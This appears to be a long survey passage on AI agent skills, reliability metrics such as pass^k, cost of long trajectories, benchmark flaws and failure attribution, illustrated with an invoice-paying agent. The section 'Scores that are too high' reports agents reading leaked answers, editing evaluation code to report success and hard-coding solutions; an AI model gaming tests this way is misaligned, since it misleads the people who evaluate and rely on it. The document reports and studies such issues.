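Sometimes the agent solving the task never found the new skills, and sometimes it followed instructions that were wrong but stated confidently. Writing the skills could also interfere with solving the task. These results don't count against Voyager's approach, because the models had to write the skills before anyone had solved the task, whereas Voyager saves programs that have already run and passed a check.

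In an earlier version of the benchmark, model-written skills lowered the success rate by an average of only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of work on agent skills. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different sets of agents, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that some tasks and skills also changed. But model-written skills showed no benefit in either version.

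The 16.6-point gain from curated skills is probably higher than a company should expect. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the researchers chose skills from the top quarter by quality. On their 12-point scale, the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

Even good skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed a needlessly elaborate method or replaced a better one the model would have used by default. Others directed the agent to software it could not debug. Success rates rose by about 20 points on tasks with skills of short or standard length, but by only 0.7 points on tasks with the most comprehensive skills. Because the tasks differed, length alone may not explain the gap.

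### Finding the right skill in a large library

An agent in everyday use has to find the right skill among many. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and made the search progressively harder on 84 SkillsBench tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
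| Curated skills, and the agent decides which to load | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| The agent searches a library that includes the curated skills | 40.1% |
| The agent searches a library without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Much of the loss occurred before the agent had to search for skills. When it could choose which curated skills to load, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and adding a few irrelevant skills reduced this to 31%. In the large library, the best search method returned 65.5% of the curated skills in its top five results, compared with 26.6% for keyword search.

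With the curated skills removed, Claude still scored three points higher than with no skills, a gain of about eight runs out of 252. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored lower than with no skills, by two points or less. Liu, Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

SkillsBench found that discovering skills was usually not the main problem, but its agents had only a small set of skills chosen for the task. The invoice agent would face a harder choice if its library contained separate routines for American and Canadian dollars. It would still have to identify the currency, which is the uncertain step, before it could pick the right routine.

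A library that adds skills from every run fills up with near-duplicates. In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,326 procedures from runs on 2,516 tasks and reduced them to 170 distinct ones. They merged two procedures only if both applied in the same situations and worked in the same way. Three model judges compared each pair, and human experts decided when the judges disagreed.

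### Learning from one task to the next

To test whether experience helps, researchers need later tasks that can benefit from earlier ones. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranged 273 software bugs from eight projects into sequences so that an agent could learn about a project as it worked. In the first trial, agents with a memory of earlier attempts did about as well as agents without one, or slightly worse. This result was inconclusive because faults in the test software kept most success rates below 8.5%, so the memory contained mainly failed attempts.

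Joshi and colleagues also placed an unrelated bug and its fix in the prompt. The model's answers changed considerably, which suggests that a poorly chosen memory can influence an agent. They did not measure whether the changed answers were worse.

EvoAgentBench gives a clearer result. It has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks, and every test task shares at least one useful procedure with a training task. Gao and colleagues tested three automatic learning methods and a set of reference skills they had prepared from the training tasks. They made 24 comparisons for each method, one for each combination of three models, two harnesses and four kinds of work.

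| Method | What the agent reuses | Average change for each model, in points | Comparisons with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | The most similar past case | −2.4, +1.5, −0.7 | 7 |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies drawn from past runs | +3.6, +2.4, +0.4 | 6 |
| GEPA | One improved prompt for every task | +1.2, +3.5, +5.7 | 4 |
| Reference skills | Procedures prepared by the researchers | +7.5, +10.5, +5.8 | 0 |

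Many of the losses are within the margin of error, but one exceeds it: with one model and harness, Memento cut the success rate on software bugs from 45.8% to 9.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute such failures to how the methods extract lessons from past runs and match them to new tasks. The experiment cannot separate these two causes because it made both steps easier for the reference skills. The model that extracted them could see the correct answers to the training tasks, and a label on each test task identified the right skills.

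The reference skills reduced the number of turns in four of the six combinations of model and harness, by at most 8.8%, and increased it in the other two, by up to 32.7%. These mixed results fit the earlier point that a model given written instructions still has to carry out the steps itself.

*GDPevo* (2026) uses a similar design for business tasks, including finance. It spreads the rules of a job over five training tasks and combines them differently in five test tasks. In a test like this, an invoice agent might learn from one training task that a supplier's country determines the currency and from another how to apply the payment limit, then need both rules to make a single payment in a test task.

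### Skills that go out of date

A skill can also become wrong without anyone changing it, so its past successes are no evidence that it still works. If the company lowers its payment limit from €15,000 to €10,000, a skill that looks up the limit will still work, but one that contains the number 15,000 will approve payments it should stop.

Direct measurements of the harm from outdated skills are hard to find. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes close with a test in which later tasks depend on earlier results and sometimes require the agent to revise what it has learned. It compares agents that start afresh, keep a fixed memory or continue to update their memory. Across 19,635 scored tasks, updating the memory did not necessarily improve later results. The test covers memory of all kinds, so it does not show how often outdated skills hurt results.

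### Reviewing, versioning and removing skills

A person can review a skill more easily than a trajectory because there is much less to read. The median SKILL.md file has about 1,200 tokens. If each invoice run produces 20,000 tokens, 300 invoices a month produce six million new tokens. One review of a skill covers every use until the skill changes.

A skill also makes some mistakes easier to see. In a trajectory, "12,400.00 USD" looks like a fact copied from an invoice, but the conversion routine shows that "USD" is applied to every dollar invoice. A clerk who knows that the company has Canadian suppliers could question that rule. The clerk may still miss the mistake, and reviewing the skill does not show whether the agent will use it in the right situations.

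Testing can help with both problems. The company could run the conversion routine on invoices with known answers, including Canadian and Australian invoices and some on which the currency is unclear, because a test set with only American invoices would miss the mistake. The company should also run the whole agent with and without the skill, as SkillsBench does, because a correct skill may still displace a better method. It should repeat these tests when the model or harness changes. With curated skills, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 61.2% of SkillsBench tasks in one harness and 53.1% in another.

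Li, Liu and colleagues propose that every skill should have a description of its expected cost, the cases it covers and a simpler fallback method. The description of the conversion routine could limit its use to invoices in US dollars and instruct the agent to ask a person if the currency is unclear. The program could enforce the limit by requiring the currency as an input and rejecting anything other than US dollars.

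Versioning means giving each revision a number and recording that number in every trajectory that uses the skill. Without this record, the company could not tell which payments used the faulty routine. The company also needs a list of the programs that call each skill, since correcting a skill may change their results. Giving each skill an owner and a review date would help the company notice when a rule, such as the payment limit, has changed.

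Removing a skill takes more than deleting its file. The spending forecast would break if it still called the deleted routine, and the agent might recreate the routine from an old trajectory labelled "success". The company therefore has to correct that label, replace or remove programs that depend on the routine, and delete stored notes that repeat its rule. It also has to recover €22,500 from its Canadian suppliers.

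## Measuring reliability and cost

The company can change its invoice agent by adding a review, a vote, a search or a library of skills. To choose between them, it must measure how often each version pays correctly and what each correct payment costs. An average success rate is not enough, because two agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability.

### pass@k and pass^k

The simplest measure is the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over all the tasks in a test. Two other measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. With *k* = 1, both equal the single-attempt success rate.

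pass@*k* suits work in which someone can check the results cheaply and keep a good one. A programmer with reliable tests can let an agent write five versions of a function and use any version that passes. pass^*k* suits work in which every attempt has consequences, such as paying suppliers or answering customers.

The table compares two agents that both succeed on 75% of attempts.

| Agent | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
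|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 99.6% | 32% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and half the time on the rest | 75% | 97% | 53% |

The second agent is more useful to the company than the first, which handles no kind of invoice correctly every time. If the second agent always handles certain kinds correctly, the company can identify them through repeated tests and have a clerk take over the others.

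pass^*k* describes repeats of one task, so it does not give the chance of paying several different invoices correctly. For four invoices picked at random, both agents have the same 32% chance of getting all four right.

To estimate these measures, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, the unbiased estimates for one task are

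pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^*k* in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The agent reads a policy document, uses tools to look up and change records, and talks to a customer played by GPT-4. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks the agent's messages for required facts. A run can pass even if the agent broke a rule, for instance by processing a return before the customer confirmed it.

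The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the retail tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. This result became well known as evidence of inconsistency, but it also shows how much the tasks differed in difficulty. If GPT-4o had been 61.2% likely to succeed at every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues also examined 36 failures that were the agent's fault. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong value in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. The invoice agent's currency mistake is this kind of error.

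These scores are out of date. Leading models routinely exceed 80% on the older tasks, according to *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 report from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. Sierra has added a harder set of banking tasks, in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules. When the set launched in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of attempts and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. After Sierra had tested 11 models, GPT-5.5 led with 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%.

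*SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^*k* by the single-attempt success rate. For *k* = 4, this ratio is the chance that the next three attempts succeed, given that the first one did. On the banking tasks, the ratio rose from 36% to 55%, so the newer model was more consistent as well as more capable. Part of the rise may come from the search tools, which Sierra standardised for the later tests.

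The benchmark itself contains errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and uses only the other 26. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repaired only six airline tasks and 12 of 114 retail tasks, so reviewers evidently disagree about what counts as an error.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an error in the answer key of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708 ($402 + $306), but the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights.

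A wrong answer key makes the agent fail every attempt at that task. For an agent that would otherwise always succeed, this lowers pass^*k* and the single-attempt rate by the same number of points. Random errors by the simulated customer lower pass^*k* more than the single-attempt rate. If they cause 20% of runs to fail, an otherwise perfect agent scores 80% on single attempts but only 33% on pass^5. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of airline runs and concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused pass^5 to be understated by nearly 50%.

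### Princeton's measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, argue that reliability involves more than repeated success. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with 12 metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
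| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. They also tested each model with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed at random. They conclude that 24 months of progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and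 barely any on GAIA.

The apparent size of the improvement depends on the scale. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and every agent scored at least 0.84 on it, which leaves little room to improve. Predictability scores ranged more widely, from 0.43 to 0.84.

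The measure of consistent outcomes is also easy to misread. If a task succeeds in a share *p̂* of runs, its consistency is

(2*p̂* − 1)².

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. The least accurate agent in the tracker therefore has a consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.81 of an agent that succeeds 79.1% of the time. A company should read this measure alongside accuracy, or use pass^*k*, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

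The results on confidence matter most for deciding which work to send to a person. After each task, the agent rated its confidence. Predictability is one minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.81 for predictability. It would have scored 0.84 by claiming 80% confidence every time.

The researchers paired this agent's successes with its failures and found that it was more confident in the success in only 54% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best figure among the 15 agents was 75%. The invoice agent's stated confidence would therefore be a poor way to pick out the invoices that need a clerk.

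Two other findings are relevant to the invoice task. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

The study is limited because it covers two benchmarks with one harness each and uses a language model to judge safety violations. The evidence on whether reliability has kept pace with capability is mixed. Newer agents succeed on every attempt at more tasks, as Sierra's results also show, but they have improved less at recognising when they are wrong.

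### Reliability on longer tasks

Most tasks in these benchmarks are short. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. They used two harnesses and three runs per task, for a total of 23,392 attempts.

In the basic ReAct harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Results on short tasks were a poor predictor of results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.8% and 74.7% on the shortest tasks, but 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest.

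The effect of task length also depended on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues split each task into weighted parts and gave partial credit through a "graceful degradation score". As tasks got longer, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls.

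Partial credit helps to compare agents that rarely finish a task, but it can overstate a payment agent's reliability. If every step had equal weight, an invoice run with 19 correct steps and one step that used the wrong currency would score 0.95, even though the company would overpay by €3,100.

The paper draws three other conclusions that need more caution:

- **Success falls faster than the *p*ⁿ model predicts.** This is true of the two weaker models the paper uses as examples. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3 should have succeeded on 74% of the tasks that take 30 minutes to two hours, and it succeeded on 85%. The average over all models also stopped falling after that point.
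- **Greater variation on long tasks is a sign of capability.** The paper divides the variance of results on long tasks by the variance on short ones. For pass-or-fail results with an average of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the two averages largely determine the ratio. For Qwen3 32B, they give 1.26, exactly the published figure. The ratio adds little to the success rates themselves.
- **The best models "melt down" most often.** The paper reports this behaviour in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs. It detects a meltdown when the agent's last five tool calls become too varied. But four different tools in five calls are enough to exceed the threshold, which could happen when an agent searches the web, opens a page, writes a file and runs it.

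The second harness let the agent write notes to itself and then added them to every prompt. On the longer tasks, the notes lowered the partial-credit score of six models, made little difference to four and clearly helped none. One likely reason is that writing and rereading notes uses up steps and context.

### What a long trajectory costs

An agent that rereads its whole record pays for the early steps again and again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first call reads 2,000, the second 4,000 and the twentieth 40,000. Over *n* steps, the total is

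2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1).

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and every call rereads the full history, an agent reads 420,000 tokens over 20 steps and 1.64 million over 40. At a fixed price per token, doubling the steps therefore almost quadruples the input cost. Input can cost much more than output. In τ-bench, it accounted for 95.9% of the GPT-4o agent's cost of $0.38 per retail task, mainly because every call included the long policy and tool descriptions.

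Caching lets the server reuse its work on text it has already read, which lowers the price of rereading. Over 20 steps, the agent reads 40,000 new tokens and 380,000 cached ones. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, together they cost as much as 78,000 new tokens.

Summaries reduce the amount of text the model rereads. Suppose instead that the harness replaces the record with a 4,000-token summary after every ten steps. The table includes the tokens the model reads to write the summaries.

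| Method | 20 steps | 40 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread everything at full price | 420,000 | 1,640,000 | 3.9 times |
| Reread everything with caching | 78,000 | 236,000 | 3.0 times |
| Summarise every ten steps, without caching | 280,000 | 628,000 | 2.2 times |

At these lengths, caching saves more than summarizing and leaves the record intact, but with summaries the cost grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. A harness can use both, although each summary changes the start of the prompt, so the server can't use its cache for that text. A summary can also omit the supplier's address, as in the earlier example, and the overpayment would then be much larger than the savings on tokens.

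### How the additions multiply the cost

The additions to the basic loop multiply the number of model calls. In the last column, each addition applies to every step of the 20-step invoice task, except repeated attempts, which apply only to the 19 steps before the payment.

| Addition | Calls relative to the basic agent | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| *r* rounds of critique and revision | 1 + 2*r* | One round: 60 calls |
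| Up to *m* whole attempts, with a lesson after each failure | About *m* | Three attempts: 60 calls |
| A vote among *N* agents | *N* | Three agents: 60 calls |
| *N* agents that answer, then debate for *R* rounds | *N*(*R* + 1) | Three agents, two rounds: 180 calls |
| A search that keeps *w* partial solutions, tries *b* next steps from each and scores every one | About 2*wb* | *w* = 2, *b* = 3: about 240 calls |

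A search that discards no branches is infeasible, because two branches at each of 20 steps would produce more than a million trajectories.

Token use can grow faster than the number of calls. If the harness keeps every critique and revision in the context, and each adds 2,000 tokens, the 60 calls in the first row use a total of 3.66 million input tokens, almost nine times as many as the basic agent. The harness can avoid most of this increase by keeping only the final version of each step.

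Dividing a task among agents with separate contexts can reduce the total number of tokens read. One agent reads 1.64 million tokens over 40 steps, while four agents that each take ten steps read 440,000 in total. In practice, duplicated work and messages between agents often use up this saving, and every kind of team in the scaling study by Kim and colleagues used more tokens than a single agent.

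### Comparing accuracy at a given cost

An agent that makes more attempts usually finds more answers, so a higher score may only reflect a larger budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising as agents used many times more tokens. A fair comparison therefore has to give every agent the same budget or report each agent's budget beside its score.

The *TAU-bench Airline* page of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the accuracy and cost of agents on the original 50 airline tasks. The last column gives the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved.

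| Model | Accuracy | Cost of all 50 tasks | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini High | 56% | $11.36 | $0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | $42.11 | $1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | $180.49 | $6.68 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | $5.43 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash High | 28% | $0.31 | $0.02 |

Claude Opus 4.1 cost almost 16 times as much as o4-mini and did no better. Only o4-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini had no cheaper competitor that was at least as accurate. All three ran in a simple harness that passes tool calls to the model.

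Most models appear twice on the page, with very different results. o4-mini High also has an entry with 18% accuracy at $20.57, and DeepSeek V3 has one with 18% at $10.73. The more expensive entry was less accurate for all the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, but more accurate for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The ranking is uncertain because each entry comes from one run on tasks that include the faulty ones. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so a difference of eight points may be due to chance. The costs don't reflect savings from caching. Princeton has since stopped adding new models so that it can work on reliability, and the page covers only models from 2025 as a result.

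Evidence on teams at equal budgets is also limited, because the teams in the scaling study had the same iteration limit as a single agent but used more tokens.

Cost per task solved leaves out any cost of a failure beyond its tokens. This is reasonable when a failed test lets the programmer try again, but a wrong payment is expensive. Suppose one agent costs €0.05 per invoice and gets 90% right, another costs €1.00 and gets 99% right, and each error costs the company €50 on average. The total cost per invoice is then €5.05 for the first agent and €1.50 for the second.

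### Scores that are too high

An agent can pass a test without solving its problems. Princeton found three ways in which its own harness let agents reach the answers to GAIA questions. The correct answer was in a file in a folder the agent could open. Some file paths contained the benchmark's name, from which the agent could work out what to look for. Agents also browsed to websites that hosted copies of the answers. Princeton has closed all three routes. It had already removed one agent from the airline leaderboard because the examples in the agent's prompt came from the test.

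Some agents exploit the scoring method instead of solving the task. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents changed the evaluation code to report success, returned hard-coded solutions, or found a project's later fix in its version history. More capable agents will probably find shortcuts that a test's designers did not foresee.

Poor work can also pass weak tests. According to research cited by Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench would have rejected half of the solutions that passed its tests. A company that relied on the benchmark score would overestimate how much of the agent's code it could use.

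Missing runs can raise a score too. In an early trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models reached their daily usage limit after finishing the short tasks but before the long ones. Leaving out the missing tasks raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

### Scores that are too low

Faults in a test can also make an agent look less capable than it is. A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one of METR's task sets by 16%, and overly strict grading lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, by 17%. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks in some tests, and that adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%.

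A low score may therefore come from the harness rather than the model. A harness can also raise a score, for example by giving the model a curated skill file. A company comparing two models should run both in the same harness, and one judging a harness should keep the model the same. Comparing models this way may still be misleading, because some models work best in the harness their developer trained them to use.

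*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. An agent that appears better overall may be better only at the kind of task most common in the test.

### When a model is the judge

Programs can check a database or a payment, but many reports and messages have no single correct form, so researchers often ask a language model to judge them. Its verdict can vary from one run to the next. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found this variation in LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use in which language models write and apply the marking criteria.

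Running the judge several times can average out random variation, but it cannot correct an error that the judge shares with the agent. Suppose the invoice agent pays 67% of invoices correctly and the judge approves all of these. If the judge also misreads half of the incorrectly paid invoices in the same way as the agent, it approves 83.5% of all invoices. A vote among several judges that misread the same invoices would give the same inflated figure.

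In general, if a judge rejects a share *f* of correct results and approves a share *m* of wrong ones, the measured success rate is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m*.

A company can estimate *f* and *m* by having human reviewers check a random sample of the judge's approvals and rejections. The reviewers need to see the original invoices, because a judge and a clerk who both see only "12,400.00 USD" would make the same mistake.

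### How many invoices a test needs

A small test cannot establish high reliability. An agent that fails on 1% of invoices has a 37% chance of processing 100 without an error. With 300 invoices the chance falls to 5%, so a company needs about 300 error-free results to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

These have to be different invoices, drawn from the same mix the agent will handle at work. Running ten invoices 30 times each also gives 300 results, and it is a good test of whether the agent is consistent on those ten. But if none of them comes from Canada, 300 correct payments don't show whether the agent would pay the supplier in Vancouver correctly.

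## Finding the step that caused a failure

A benchmark can show how often the invoice agent pays the wrong amount, but to prevent more wrong payments, the company also has to know which step to fix. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed trajectory. It takes people a long time, and models are still unreliable at it, partly because "the step that caused the failure" can mean several things.

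### First, decisive and visible errors

Suppose the invoice agent misspells the supplier's name in an internal note at step 2 and makes the currency mistake at step 4.

| | Where it occurs | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| First error (the earliest mistake) | Step 2, the misspelled name | None, the agent still pays €11,160 |
| Decisive error (the earliest mistake whose repair would have saved the run) | Step 4, Canadian dollars recorded as US dollars | The agent pays €8,060 |
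| Visible failure (the point at which someone can see that something went wrong) | After step 20, when the supplier reports the overpayment | None, the money has gone |

Without the misspelling, step 4 would be both the first error and the decisive one. In either case, someone starting from the supplier's report has to work back through 16 steps that each followed correctly from the one before.

Changing a step can also prevent a failure even if that step wasn't a mistake. If the agent had requested the rate for Canadian dollars at step 10, it would have paid the right amount, even though the wrong currency came from step 4. But a company that fixed only step 10 would still have the wrong currency in its records.

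### The Who&When study

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known test of failure attribution. It defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the trajectory that results from replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one. The mistake at step *t* is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes qualify, the decisive error is the earliest one.

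Under the definition, the later actions are also "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the misspelled name decisive too, because the adjustment would also correct step 4. The definition distinguishes the two mistakes only if the agent continues on its own after the repair.

The dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of multi-agent systems that failed to answer a question. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled a team for that question, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

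Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent at fault, the decisive step and the reason, and marked any label they were unsure of. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, and then each expert checked another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Since only one expert labelled each log at first, the study can't show how often two experts working independently would have chosen the same step.

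Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the culprit in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

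The table averages the results with and without the correct answer to the question in the prompt.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

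In the study's headline results, the agent responsible for a failure was identified 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. These results come from different methods, so a developer using only one would not get both. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would find the step about 12% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

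Rough answers can still help. On the long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the correct one 43% of the time. All three methods also agreed with the experts on which agent in Magentic-One made decisive errors most often. A company could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual diagnoses behind it are wrong.

### How far the methods of 2026 have come

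*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested a more elaborate method on the same 184 logs. In the first stage, a model lists everything that looks slightly wrong and graphs the dependencies between steps. It links two steps only if it judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then uses the graph to propose a decisive error.

In the second stage, another model examines the neighbouring steps in the graph. It writes a corrected version of the log and predicts how the run would have ended if only the first *i* steps had been corrected. The step whose correction most improves the predicted ending, compared with correcting only the steps before it, becomes a strong candidate for the cause of the failure.

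Averaged over six models, DCFA found the decisive step in 44.8% of the short logs and 20.7% of the long ones. The best earlier method, ECHO, found it in 32.3% and 16.7%. DCFA's lead on the long logs is only about two logs out of 58. The original step-by-step method averaged 27.7% and 13.5% with the same six models, so better models account for part of the progress since 2025.

DCFA also has two limitations that matter for the invoice agent. It uses the correct answer, which the company learns only when the supplier complains. It also relies on a model to predict what a correction would have changed, without rerunning anything, and that prediction may be wrong. The second stage raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7% but increased the time per log from about 32 seconds to 300.

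Other methods from 2026, including *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) and *StepFinder* (2026), also use these logs. *StepFinder* saves time by using a language model only to convert the text into numbers. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares on both groups of logs, but steps are still much harder to identify than agents. *DeFA* (2026) merges the two groups, so its scores are not directly comparable with DCFA's. Because so many methods target the same 184 logs, some of the improvement may not carry over to other systems.

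A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes about labels by planting the errors. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset's creators inserted a mistake into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed trajectories with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent trajectories because methods already get nearly all of them right.

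That success may be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the dataset, the process used to plant errors left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A developer who used this rule on the invoice agent would probably blame step 20.

### Judging every step

A model can judge each step in turn instead of looking for a single step that caused the failure. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 trajectories containing 8,509 steps. The trajectories came from five models attempting 200 tasks, drawn equally from HotpotQA, GAIA and two tests of tool use, one of them τ²-bench.

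Each step gets a label of +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the invoice run, step 4 would get −1, and so would the conversion at step 11 and the payment at step 20.

Two experts labelled every trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767) and settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three models, which might have pushed them towards the same answers. A separate group that labelled 100 of the trajectories without these suggestions agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

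Of the 20 models tested as judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking did best. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of trajectories. The two scores can differ much more. A judge that wrongly approves the invoice agent's step 4 but labels the other 19 steps correctly gets 95% of steps right and still misses the first error.

Finding the first error also got harder as trajectories grew longer. On the longest quarter of trajectories from each source, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22. The judges tended to approve too many steps and had particular trouble with steps labelled 0. It is often unclear whether a search was worthwhile until the agent uses its results or fails to.

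These scores look much better than those on Who&When, but the tests differ. Almost half of the trajectories in AgentProcessBench were successful, and a judge gets full credit for correctly finding no error in one of these. Most of the benchmark's trajectories are also far shorter than Magentic-One's logs.

### Where longer tasks break down

To see how failures change as tasks get longer, researchers need tasks that differ mainly in length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HORIZON for this purpose. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent that repeats a failed action 50 times does not make a short task long. The benchmark lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together.

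The researchers collected more than 3,100 trajectories from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success generally stayed steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating systems and databases, while the robot's success fell steeply almost at once.

The *p*ⁿ model predicts the largest losses at the start. A plateau followed by a drop would instead fit a risk of failure that rises during the task. It could also mean that the added parts were harder than the original ones, since each level of HORIZON adds subtasks rather than a fixed number of equal steps.

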